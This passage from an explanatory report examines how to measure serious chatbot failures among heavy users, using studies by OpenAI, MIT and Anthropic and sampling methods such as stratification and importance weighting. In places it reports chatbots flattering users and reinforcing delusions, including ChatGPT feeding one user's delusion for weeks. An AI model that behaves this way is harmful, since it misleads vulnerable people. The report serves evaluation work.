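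Phang and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the cohort. They began following people only once those people were already heavy users, so the data can't show how anyone became one. Selecting users on a single day also creates a misleading trend, because someone selected on an unusually busy day will probably use the chatbot less later, whatever the chatbot does. Among users with at least 14 days of activity, rates of affective cues stayed flat or fell for most and rose for a small number. An evaluator looking for users who are developing problems should care most about the users whose rates rose.

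### Heavy use in a 28-day trial

The other part of the study was a randomized trial, which Fang and colleagues report in detail. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed it. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal and free choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

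The researchers then divided the participants into ten equal groups by total time spent. Longer use was associated with less socializing, more emotional dependence and more problematic use. The changes over the four weeks were statistically significant in the highest groups. In a separate analysis that adjusted for each person's starting point, people who used the chatbot more also ended the month lonelier. The correlation between time spent and the change in socializing was −0.217, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change.

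"Heavy" use is relative. Participants in the trial averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65 minutes. The manic user in the lawsuit allegedly received a reply about every two minutes for two days. The trial provides no evidence about use at that level, and little about children, because the participants' average age was 39.9. More than 60% of recruits did not finish, and people whose lives were getting worse may have been among the most likely to leave.

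In the trial, lonelier participants showed more affective cues in their conversations on nearly every measure, but having few social contacts was only very weakly linked to using the chatbot for longer. For an evaluator trying to find isolated people, what users write is probably a better guide than how long they use the chatbot.

### Vulnerability and topic on Claude

In Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues looked at what happened in each conversation rather than how much people used the chatbot. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest. In a test, the screening kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so the published rates may be slightly low.

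About 1,140 conversations in the sample (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. Severe potential to distort value judgments, as when someone hands all moral decisions to the chatbot, appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and severe potential to distort actions in about 1 in 6,000. The researchers also graded four "amplifying factors". Severe vulnerability was the most common, at about 1 in 300. According to Anthropic's summary, severe attachment appeared in 1 in 1,200 conversations, severe dependence in 1 in 2,500 and severe deference to the chatbot's authority in 1 in 3,900. The more severe each factor was, the more often the conversation had the potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions.

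This is good evidence for using signs of crisis as a marker, but most conversations in a stratum built on them would still be acceptable. Severe vulnerability is more than four times as common as severe potential to distort beliefs, so even if all 1,140 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, over three-quarters of the conversations with such users would contain no severe distortion of that kind.

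Topic is another possible marker, and a cheap one, because moderate or severe potential for distortion was so much more common in conversations about relationships than in those about software. Conversations about health, and about society and culture, were in between, at roughly 5% each. (Anthropic's chart puts relationships nearer 9.5% than the 8% given in the study.)

Because of privacy limits, Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation and could not follow users across conversations. The 1,140 conversations could have come from 1,140 users or from 100. Someone who opened forty short chats in a week to ask whether her partner was lying might not have had any of them flagged. Anthropic says that its safeguards also work mainly on individual exchanges, and that user-level research could help it recognize sustained patterns.

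Evaluators can't rely on low user ratings to find the heavy-use tail, because they would miss people who don't realize the chatbot has misled them. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were below average when users had apparently acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it, but users who had apparently adopted a false belief still rated their conversations well.

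### Symptom or cause

The researchers randomized the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk, so the trial does not establish that heavy use makes people worse. Some participants may have talked to the chatbot more because they were having a bad month.

The OpenAI and MIT study shows how misleading such choices can be. When the researchers assigned people to voice or text at random, they found no clear evidence that voice produced more affective cues. Yet in ordinary use, most of these cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text ones, apparently because people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak. Such people could also choose to spend more time with the model.

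The random assignment doesn't cleanly separate the two. It changed how long people talked, from 4.35 minutes a day with text to 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. But the voices also changed the conversations themselves, so any difference in outcome could come from the extra time or from the voice. A cleaner experiment would keep the same chatbot and assign people different daily time limits.

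Longer studies have the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Most of those who used it intensely at the start still did. After the researchers adjusted for earlier well-being and current use, initial use was linked to later well-being only weakly and indirectly, through continued heavy use. People who kept using it heavily also spent less time with others in person, which was associated with lower well-being. Chatbots may have displaced human company, or people may have become unhappy first and then withdrawn into the app. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured current use, time with others and final well-being in the same survey.

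Causation may run in both directions. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier work in which people turned to AI companions because they were lonely, and continued use deepened their isolation. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) cites a study that linked intensive use and frequent self-disclosure to lower well-being, particularly among people without offline support.

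The best evidence against a strong general effect comes from a trial summarized in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The trial randomly assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or play word games for 21 days, and found no overall difference in loneliness or social health. Unlike the OpenAI and MIT trial, it had a comparison group that wasn't chatting. But a trial of 183 people would almost certainly miss an effect that affects one user in a thousand.

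To choose strata, the evaluator doesn't need to know whether heavy use causes distress or results from it. If distressed people use the chatbot heavily, heavy use helps locate them either way. The question matters when someone proposes a remedy such as a daily limit. If long use is only a symptom, the limit might just cut off a person who has nobody else to talk to, and the provider would do better to improve the replies.

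The trials measured how people felt, whereas an evaluator has to count failures in the model's replies. A user can become lonelier even when every reply is unobjectionable, or receive a terrible reply and not be troubled by it. Evidence that heavy users fare worse is therefore only indirect evidence that they receive more serious failures.

### When light users account for more of the harm

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. When that happens, a program aimed only at the high-risk group misses most of the cases. This is part of what he called the prevention paradox. It could apply to chatbots, because there might be so many light users that most serious failures happen to them.

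A short calculation decides the matter. Let $h$ be the share of all replies that go to heavy users, and let $R$ be the failure rate per reply for heavy users divided by the rate for light users. Heavy users meet more failures in total if

$$R\,h > 1-h, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad R > \frac{1-h}{h}.$$

On the fictional platform, heavy users receive 2.0 million of the 11.9 million replies, so $h$ is 0.168 and the threshold is about 5. The assumed ratio is 50, so heavy users meet most of the failures. If the ratio were 3, they would meet 6 failures a week and light users about 10, and Rose's warning would apply.

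The threshold and the failure ratio have to use the same unit, either people or replies. Heavy users are 1% of users, so the threshold is 99 if $h$ is a share of people. The ratio of 50 is per reply, so someone who compared it with 99 would wrongly conclude that light users encounter most of the failures. Each heavy user also receives 20 times as many replies as a light user, so the ratio per person is 1,000, well above 99.

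The Claude data are a real example, with topics in place of users. According to Anthropic's chart, business and finance came up in about 26% of conversations, and about 1.2% of those had moderate or severe potential for distortion, which is about 0.31% of all conversations. Relationships and lifestyle had a much higher rate, about 8%, but the chart shows only that the topic's share of conversations was below 8%. If the share was close to 8%, relationship conversations with this potential made up about 0.64% of all conversations, twice the figure for business and finance. If the share was below 3.9%, they made up less than the business and finance figure. The two groups may overlap, because a conversation can belong to several topics. The higher rate is therefore not enough to establish which topic accounts for more of the problem.

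Before labelling any replies, the evaluator knows $h$ from the usage logs but can only guess $R$, so they have reason to sample light users too, even if they expect heavy users to dominate. If $R$ turns out to be low, changing the model for everyone will probably prevent more failures than special protection for the tail. Individual heavy users would still be at greater risk than individual light users, and how much that should count is an ethical question.

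### Fixing the groups before looking at the results

With six markers and several possible cut-offs for each, an evaluator can define the tail in many ways, and some definitions will look alarming or reassuring by luck. Suppose that someone tries three cut-offs for each of the six markers, and that in truth none of the 18 resulting groups differs from other users. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

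$$1-0.95^{18} \approx 0.60.$$

The markers overlap, so the real chance would be somewhat lower, but still far above 5%. The same freedom to choose a definition lets a provider search for one that makes the tail look safe.

Medical researchers deal with this by registering their questions in advance. The OpenAI and MIT team did so too, but their registered questions were about the effects of voice and topic. The comparison by time spent, which matters most here, was not one of them, so it deserves a little less confidence.

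An evaluator can fix the strata in advance as follows.

1. Use two periods. Measure the markers over four weeks, and draw the conversations to be judged from the week after. A reply in the judged week then cannot influence which stratum its user belongs to.

2. Take the markers from the user's side: volume, time of day, age and the user's own messages. Leave out the chatbot's replies and the user's ratings. A stratum defined by flattering replies, for example, would have a high failure rate partly by definition.

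3. Write the cut-offs as fixed numbers, such as 150 replies a week. There is always a top 1% or a top 1,000, even on a platform where nobody uses the chatbot very much, and the amount of use needed to enter that group changes as the platform grows.

4. Put every user in exactly one stratum by applying the rules in a fixed order. One workable order is minors, then people with signs of crisis, then heavy users whose messages are often emotional, then other heavy users, then new users with too little history to classify, then everyone else. Nobody drops out, so the light users whom Rose would worry about stay in the sample.

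5. Test the rules on an older month that will play no part in the verdict. Check that no stratum is too small to sample from, and that the people in known incidents would have landed where they should. It is fine to look at failures in this older data and to adjust the cut-offs.

6. Date the final rules and lodge them with someone outside the team before anyone labels a reply from the judged week. If a rule later proves unworkable, report the results under both the old version and the new one.

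The two periods can miss a short burst of heavy use. The manic user's whole alleged episode in the lawsuit lasted 48 hours, and a four-week history would have placed a person like that among the light or new users. A separate stratum can cover anyone who exceeds a set number of replies within 24 hours during the judged week. These users should not be grouped with the other heavy users, because a failing chatbot may be what kept them talking.

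## Choosing what to count: replies, conversations or people

After fixing the strata, the evaluator still has to choose whether to divide failures by replies, conversations or people. All three are reasonable, but they give heavy use different weights. On the fictional platform, heavy users account for 1% of users, about 1.25% of conversations and about 17% of replies.

The failure rate changes too, from 1 in 108,000 replies to 1 in 36,500 conversations and 1 in 9,100 people, if no conversation or person has more than one failure. All three figures are correct, but a provider that wants to look safe will prefer the rate per reply, while a lawyer suing the provider will prefer the rate per person.

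Counting messages instead of conversations can give a heavy user less weight. In the case logs of 19 users, the person with 527 short conversations makes up about 5% of the users and 11% of the conversations, but under 7% of the messages.

### Length-biased sampling

Suppose a reviewer draws one of the week's replies at random and then reads the whole conversation around it. A conversation with 40 replies has 40 chances of selection, and one with two replies has two. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling. If conversation $i$ has $L_i$ replies, its chance of selection on each draw is $L_i/\sum_j L_j$, so the average length of the conversations the reviewer reads is

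$$\frac{\sum_i L_i^2}{\sum_i L_i} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the ordinary mean length and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. The more unequal the lengths, the larger the distortion. The platform's mean is about 3 replies. If all conversations within a group are equally long, the reviewer's mean is about 8.8.

Real logs can be far more lopsided. The longest thread in the 19-user logs contains 5,067 of the 391,562 messages. A message drawn at random has about a 1 in 77 chance of coming from that thread, while a conversation drawn at random has a 1 in 4,761 chance of being that thread.

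Sampling conversations at random removes the bias toward long conversations, because each one has the same chance of being picked whatever its length. Sampling users at random and reading everything they wrote that week also removes it. Only sampling users gives each person an equal chance, because sampling conversations still favors people who start many of them.

Length bias does no harm if the question is about replies. The error comes from sampling one unit and reporting another. If an evaluator draws conversations at random, grades one reply from each and reports the result as the share of bad replies, heavy users would supply 1.25% of the graded replies instead of 17%. The expected failure rate would be about 1 in 620,000, when the true rate is nearly six times higher. An evaluator can easily make the same mistake when replaying one reply from each old conversation to a new model.

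### OpenAI's estimates by user and by message

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how common three kinds of sensitive conversation were on ChatGPT, both as a share of weekly users and as a share of messages.

| Possible signs of | Weekly users | Messages | Messages ÷ users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | about 1/7 |
| Suicidal planning, ideation or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | definitions differ |
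| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1/5 |

The message figures look reassuringly small, but they would be smaller than the user figures even if nothing were wrong with the measurement, because someone in crisis also asks about dinner. Let $u$ be the share of users affected and $m$ the share of messages showing signs. Let $a$ be the number of messages an affected user sends, as a multiple of the average user's number, and let $f$ be the fraction of those messages that show signs. Then

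$$m = u\,a\,f, \quad\text{so}\quad a f = \frac{m}{u}.$$

For psychosis or mania, $af$ is about 1/7. If the average user sent 21 messages a week (an invented number), the average affected user would send about three that showed signs of either.

The two figures give only the product of how many messages affected people send, relative to the average, and the share of those messages that show signs. Affected people might send an average number of messages, with signs in a seventh of them, or ten times the average, with signs in only 1.4%. In the second case, they would belong to the heavy-use tail. So these estimates do not establish whether people in crisis are heavy users.

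Rounding makes even the product imprecise. A published 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the 1/7 could be as low as 1/15 or nearly as high as 1/4. For emotional reliance, the range is 0.16 to 0.24. Because these ranges overlap, the figures don't show that signs of emotional reliance appear in a larger share of an affected person's messages than signs of psychosis do.

The suicide figures for users and messages use different definitions. The user figure (0.15%) covers only explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, while the message figure (0.05%) also includes ideation and implicit indicators. Any message that meets the narrow definition probably also meets the wide one. If so, at most 0.05% of messages meet the narrow definition and at least 0.15% of users meet the wide one, so the ratio of message share to user share would be at most 1/3 under either definition.

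Adding up the user figures can also count the same person more than once, because one person can show several kinds of sign. The share of weekly users with at least one sign is between 0.15% and 0.37%. Platformer calculated that 0.07% of 800 million weekly users is 560,000 people. On the same base, the combined range is 1.2 million to about 3 million people.

None of these numbers is a failure rate, but OpenAI did report that an update had cut undesired replies by an estimated 65% for the first two categories and 80% for the third. Outsiders can't convert those cuts into a number of bad replies without the starting rate, since a fall from 20% to 7% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both 65% cuts. The updated model also scored 91% on a test of more than 1,000 suicide and self-harm conversations. OpenAI had picked those conversations to be difficult, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million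 people wouldn't show how many received a bad reply.

### Why a weekly figure doesn't give a yearly one

In a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. Assuming the same people use ChatGPT all year, the yearly share is between 0.15%, if the same individuals show signs every week, and 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if different individuals do each week. If an affected person shows signs in an average of $k$ weeks of the year, the yearly share is $7.8\%/k$, or about 2% when $k$ is four. OpenAI has not published anything that would determine $k$.

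Weekly counts also have a length bias. A ten-week crisis appears in about ten of them, while a weekend crisis appears in one or two. Someone who opens ChatGPT every week is in every week's denominator, while someone who tries it once is in only one. A weekly snapshot therefore gives more weight to regular users and long crises than a count of everyone who used the chatbot during the year.

OpenAI does not appear to have updated the percentages since. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users above 900 million in February, which would mean 630,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania if the 0.07% still held. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores on deliberately hard conversations and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Any new percentages may be hard to compare with the old ones, because OpenAI expects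 its definitions and methods to keep changing.

OpenAI's first report on teenagers, from October 2026, found that less than 2% of them use ChatGPT for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The article doesn't give the period for that figure, which affects how many teenagers count as heavy users. If the figure is for a typical day, many more teenagers could use ChatGPT for that long at some point in a year.

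OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the teenage conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user took one or ended the chat within five minutes. That figure is a share of conversations. Suppose nine teenagers each see a reminder in one conversation and stop, while a tenth sees one in each of nine conversations and ignores them all. Half of the conversations end well, and nine of the ten teenagers stop, but a safety reviewer should worry about the tenth.

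### Risk per person

To get from replies to people, the evaluator has to add up repeated exposure. If each of a person's $n$ replies fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx np \quad\text{when } np \text{ is small.}$$

A heavy user on the fictional platform receives 200 replies a week at a risk of 1 in 20,000 each, for a weekly risk of about 1%. A light user receives 10 at a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 each, for a weekly risk of 1 in 100,000. As calculated earlier, the heavy user's weekly risk is 1,000 times the light user's, although the risk per reply is only 50 times as high.

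If usage stays the same for a year, the formula gives a heavy user about a 41% chance of meeting at least one serious failure, compared with about 1 in 1,900 for a light user.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless replies and the evaluator counts anyone with a flag as affected. Even if the model never failed, about 2% of heavy users and 0.1% of light users would appear to be affected. An evaluator could easily mistake this twentyfold gap for evidence about the model.

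### When failures cluster in the same people

The 41% figure depends on every heavy user facing the same risk and on each reply failing independently of the others. Neither is likely. ChatGPT reinforced Allan Brooks's delusion for weeks, which would be very unlikely if failures were rare and independent.

Suppose, as in the earlier example of emotional use, that 1,000 of the 10,000 heavy users account for 98 of the 100 weekly failures. If the same 1,000 people stay at high risk all year, nearly all of them will experience at least one failure, but only about 100 of the other 9,000 will. The total is about 1,100 people, or 11% of heavy users, whereas the formula with an average $p$ predicts about 4,100. There are 5,200 failures in both cases, but those affected experience nearly five each on average instead of 1.3.

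Failures that come in bursts have a similar effect. If a conversation that goes wrong produces ten bad replies in a row, the week's 100 failures reach ten heavy users, and the weekly risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. The expected number of failures per person, $np$, is correct however the failures cluster. But clustering makes the formula's estimate of the number of people affected wrong, usually too high, because a person's second failure increases the number of failures without increasing the number of people affected.

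Clustering also makes any estimate less certain than the number of replies suggests. Suppose an evaluator samples $m$ replies from each user, and the correlation between two replies to the same user is $\rho$. If a single reply's result has variance $\sigma^2$, the average over one user's replies has variance

$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

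The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. With 200 replies from each of 50 heavy users and a correlation of only 0.05, it is about 11. The 10,000 replies carry as much information as about 900 independent ones, and the margin of error is more than three times as wide as it would be if all 10,000 were independent. Taking one reply from each of 10,000 people would avoid this loss of information, but it would hide anything that builds up over a conversation.

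Since nobody knows $\rho$ in advance, the evaluator can instead resample by user. The evaluator lists the sampled users, draws the same number from the list with replacement, keeps all the replies of each person drawn and recalculates the failure rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate range for the failure rate.

Suppose a sample of 500 heavy users with 200 replies each contains five failures. Resampling single replies gives a range of 1 to 10 failures per 100,000 replies, regardless of who received the failures. Resampling users gives the same range if five different people received one failure each. If one person received all five, resampling users gives a range of 0 to 15, and more than a third of the resamples omit that person and therefore contain no failures.

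If the sample contains no failures, resampling is useless because every repetition also gives zero. The rule of three still works if the evaluator counts people. If a sample of 500 heavy users has no failures, the upper limit is 3/500, or 0.6% of heavy users a week. Using 3/100,000 replies instead would greatly overstate the certainty that a sample of 500 people provides.

In its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), OpenAI reports comparing models on live traffic before launch. It acknowledges "wide error bars" because undesired replies were so rare and the tests relatively small. The early results suggested, with low statistical confidence, that GPT-5.1 Instant was worse on emotional reliance than the October version of GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI does not say whether it calculated the error bars by reply or by user. If it treated replies to the same person as independent,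 the error bars should be wider still.

### Matching the unit to the question

An evaluator should divide by whatever the decision is about, and a figure for people also needs a period.

| Question | Unit |
|---|---|
| Does the new model answer the same messages better than the old one? | Replies |
| How often does a thread go wrong, and how many must a reviewer read to find one that does? | Conversations |
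| How many people met a serious failure, and how exposed is any one of them? | People, over a stated period |

Counting replies and counting people can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model has become safer. For example, an update might make the chatbot more engaging, so that heavy users receive 400 replies a week instead of 200, while their risk per reply falls from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 25,000. The risk per reply would be 20% lower, but a heavy user's weekly risk would rise from 1% to 1.6%.

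Conversations are the least reliable denominator because their number depends on the design of the app. If the provider started a new thread automatically after every 20 replies, heavy users would have 100,000 conversations a week instead of 50,000. With the same 100 failures, the rate would drop from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000, even though users would be no safer.

Some failures can't be seen in any single conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes users who show subtle signs of harmful intent in one chat and make a related request in another, where it looks innocent. A reviewer who reads the two chats separately could reasonably pass both, and a count of failed conversations would then miss the failure, however many conversations the reviewer samples.

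OpenAI's remedy is a "safety summary", a short note about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later chats for a limited time. In tests spanning several conversations, the company reported that safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. It designed these tests around hard cases, so the gains may not carry over to ordinary traffic. They are still decent evidence that a model needs information from earlier chats, and a person grading its replies would need it too.

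Missed warnings are another failure of this kind. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, tested more than a dozen teenage accounts and found that ChatGPT often alerted parents late, or not at all, to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Geo News reports that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such history. OpenAI disputes the test because linking a parent's account can take hours. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough. Whoever is right, the natural measure is the time from a teenager's first warning sign to the alert, which requires following the account because the delay can't be measured from any single reply.

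For harm that builds across chats, the reviewer should read a person's conversations in order and give one verdict on the whole period. The verdict should include the number of failures, so that someone who encountered thirty doesn't look the same as someone who encountered one. This requires a lot of reading, at 200 replies per heavy user per week, and is more intrusive than reading isolated chats. It also counts accounts rather than people. Two siblings sharing a login look like one person, and someone who discusses suicide only in temporary chats may look like a light user with nothing wrong.

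## Drawing the sample and weighting it back

Suppose the evaluator of the fictional platform has chosen conversations as the unit and has enough readers to review 10,000 of the week's 4.01 million. About 110 conversations contain a serious failure, 100 of them with heavy users and 10 with light users. The evaluator doesn't know these counts. Assume the readers recognize every failure they see. A random draw of 10,000 would usually contain no failures, so it makes sense to read more conversations from heavy users than their 1.25% share. The sample then overrepresents heavy users, and the evaluator has to correct for that before reporting a rate.

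Skipping the weighting can badly distort the result. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) looked for errors in English translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. A panel of language models checked 3,000 items, chosen to include many more risky-looking ones than a random draw would, and found major errors in 6.9%. Weighting each risk group by its size in the whole collection lowered the estimate to 2.9%. The 500 items ranked riskiest contained about 140 of the 207 major errors. The rest were in lower-ranked groups, so a review of only those 500 items would have missed them.

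### Dividing by the chance of selection

The standard correction dates from 1952 and carries the names of two American statisticians, Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson. Let $y_i$ be 1 if conversation $i$ contains a serious failure and 0 if not, and let $\pi_i$ be the chance that the sample $s$ includes it. The estimated total is

$$\hat{Y}=\sum_{i\in s}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

The factor $1/\pi_i$ is the design weight. A conversation with a one-in-ten chance of selection stands for ten conversations.

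To see why this works, let $I_i$ be 1 if the sample includes conversation $i$ and 0 if not. The sum then runs over all $N$ conversations, and because $I_i$ averages $\pi_i$ over repeated draws,

$$E[\hat{Y}]=\sum_{i=1}^{N}E[I_i]\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i .$$

The proof requires only that the evaluator knows $\pi_i$ for every sampled conversation and that $\pi_i>0$ for every conversation that could contain a failure. It holds however the failures are distributed. But the result is about the average over many samples, and the evaluator has only one.

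In a simple random sample every conversation has the same chance, 1 in 401, so each failure found adds 401 to the estimate. The standard error, which measures how far estimates typically fall from the truth, is

$$N\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\approx 4{,}010{,}000\times\sqrt{\frac{0.0000274}{10{,}000}}\approx 210.$$

That is nearly twice the total being estimated. The estimate can only be 0, 401, 802 and so on, so no sample of this kind can produce an estimate close to 110.

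### Splitting the budget between heavy and light users

A stratified sample draws separately from each stratum. If the evaluator reads $n_h$ of the $N_h$ conversations in stratum $h$, each has a design weight of $N_h/n_h$, and the variance of the estimated total is roughly

$$\sum_h \frac{N_h^2S_h^2}{n_h},\qquad S_h^2=p_h(1-p_h),$$

where $p_h$ is the failure rate in the stratum. Dividing the sample in proportion to stratum size would be nearly useless here. It would assign 125 conversations to heavy users, about what a random draw gives anyway, and the standard error would still be about 210.

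Now suppose the evaluator reads 5,000 conversations from each group. A heavy user's conversation has a weight of 10 and a light user's has a weight of 792. When failures are rare, each stratum adds to the variance roughly the number of its failures times the weight of each. That is 100 × 10 = 1,000 for heavy users and 10 × 792 = 7,920 for light users, and the square root of the sum is about 94. For heavy users alone, the standard error falls from about 200 under random sampling to 32. (Allowing for the fact that the sample takes in a tenth of this stratum would lower the 32 to about 30.)

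The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out the best split in 1934. Minimizing the variance for a fixed total $n$ means that moving one conversation from any stratum to another must bring no gain, so $N_h^2S_h^2/n_h^2$ has to be equal everywhere. Hence

$$n_h=n\,\frac{N_hS_h}{\sum_k N_kS_k}.$$

On the platform, $N_hS_h$ is about 2,230 for heavy users and 6,290 for light users, so heavy users get about 26% of the sample, or 2,620 conversations. The standard error is about 85.

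*Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021) states that the formula assumes every item takes the same effort to sample and the evaluator can estimate $S_h$. The first assumption is false here because a heavy user's conversation has 40 replies and a light user's has 2.5. If reading time is proportional to length, the textbook adjustment divides each $N_hS_h$ by the square root of the reading time per conversation. Heavy users' share then drops to about 8% of the conversations, although they would still take up well over half of the reading.

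For the second assumption, a rough guess at $S_h$ from an older review is usually enough, even though $S_h$ depends on the failure rate that the evaluator is trying to find. For example, the even split gives heavy users nearly twice as many conversations as Neyman's formula does, but the error rises only from 85 to 94.

Neyman's split is also best only for estimating the platform-wide total. For heavy users alone, its standard error is 44, compared with 32 for the even split. The even split is therefore better for an evaluator who mainly wants to know what happens to heavy users, though its estimate of the total is slightly less precise.

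### Giving each conversation its own chance

Importance sampling drops the fixed groups and lets the chance of selection vary from one conversation to the next. Let $p(x)$ be the chance of drawing conversation $x$ in a plain random draw, which is $1/N$, and let $q(x)$ be its chance under a draw that favors risky conversations. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ changes nothing:

$$\frac{Y}{N}=\sum_x p(x)\,y(x)=\sum_x q(x)\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,y(x)\right].$$

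The right-hand side is the average of the bracket when conversations are drawn from $q$. So the evaluator draws $m$ conversations from $q$, multiplies each result by $p/q$ and takes the mean. The identity holds as long as $q(x)$ is above zero wherever there is a failure. When $m$ is small compared with the traffic, a conversation's chance of inclusion is about $m\,q(x)$, and the method is nearly the same as Horvitz and Thompson's.

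The ideal $q$ would be proportional to $y$. Every draw would then be a failure and the error would be zero, but the evaluator would have to know in advance which conversations were failures. Conversation length can serve as a crude substitute for $y$. Picking random replies and reading the conversations around them oversamples long conversations, but dividing each result by the length of its conversation removes this bias and makes the procedure a decent form of importance sampling. On the platform, 10,000 such draws would include about 1,680 conversations with heavy users, and the standard error would be 88.

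| Design, 10,000 conversations read | Conversations with heavy users | Failures found, on average | Standard error, all users | Standard error, heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 125 | 0.3 | 210 | 200 |
| Even split | 5,000 | 10 | 94 | 32 |
| Neyman's split | 2,620 | 5 | 85 | 44 |
| In proportion to length | 1,680 | 3 | 88 | 55 |

Sampling by length does nearly as well as Neyman's split and doesn't require a guess about failure rates. It works because long conversations on this platform fail more often. If all 110 failures were in light users' short chats, sampling by length would have a standard error of 229, larger than a simple random sample's.

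Companies already use importance sampling at scale for other kinds of content. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to images and other posts breaking a given rule. A post's sampling weight is

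$$w=C\,(s^{\gamma}+\epsilon),$$

where $C$ is its number of views, $s$ is a risk score from an existing classifier, $\gamma$ sets how strongly the score counts and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps low-scoring posts within reach. Posts without a score get a stand-in, such as the day's median. In three policy areas, using the score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 compared with sampling by views alone.

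Relying more heavily on the score when sampling eventually makes the estimates less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 draws, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. At $\gamma=4$, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at $\gamma=1$ because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated each estimate. Dobi and colleagues therefore advise using the smallest $\gamma$ that finds enough violations.

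Private chats usually have one reader, so they have no close equivalent to views. A chatbot evaluator would more naturally weight by replies or count people. Pinterest's team leaves measuring the share of users who saw at least one violation to future work, and suggests sampling users first and then views within each user. If chats were sampled this way, a conversation's chance of inclusion would be the chance of drawing its user times the chance of drawing the conversation once that user has been drawn.

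*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same identity to the answers a model might give to one prompt. The researchers draw answers from a deliberately less safe model and reweight them to estimate how often the original model would produce something harmful. Telemetry can't show that rate because it records only the answer the user got.

### A cheap screen before a costly review

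In a two-phase design a cheap, fallible test covers everything, and then careful reviewers examine a known fraction of the cases that the test flagged and a known fraction of those it didn't. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Tenenbein, who chose the sizes of the two phases by weighing cost against precision. With $N_F$ flagged and $N_U$ unflagged conversations, of which reviewers read $n_F$ and $n_U$ and find $y_F$ and $y_U$ failures, the estimate is

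$$\hat{Y}=\frac{N_F}{n_F}\,y_F+\frac{N_U}{n_U}\,y_U .$$

The reviewed conversations must be picked at random within each group, and the reviewers must judge them correctly, but the classifier used for screening can be poor. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that a bad classifier makes a stratified estimate less efficient but cannot bias it, as long as humans make the final judgement.

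Psychiatric researchers have long worked this way. In *Social stress and depression during pregnancy and in the postnatal period*, a study of British Pakistani mothers, 714 women filled in a short questionnaire. The researchers then interviewed 191 of the 261 who scored high and 46 of the 453 who scored low. Each interviewed high scorer represented about 1.4 women, and each interviewed low scorer represented nearly ten.

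*Reliability of Nationwide Prevalence Estimates of Dementia*, a review of Brazilian surveys, notes that two-phase studies rarely examine people who passed the screen. In two of the surveys that corrected for the screen's mistakes, the estimated prevalence of dementia almost doubled.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide led by the UK AI Security Institute, gives AI evaluators similar advice. It recommends reviewing transcripts that an automatic scanner did not flag, sampling transcripts of different lengths, and oversampling rare but critical categories such as mental health crises. The last two recommendations are meant for exploring logs, where weights don't matter, but anyone who calculates a rate from such a sample needs to weight the transcripts.

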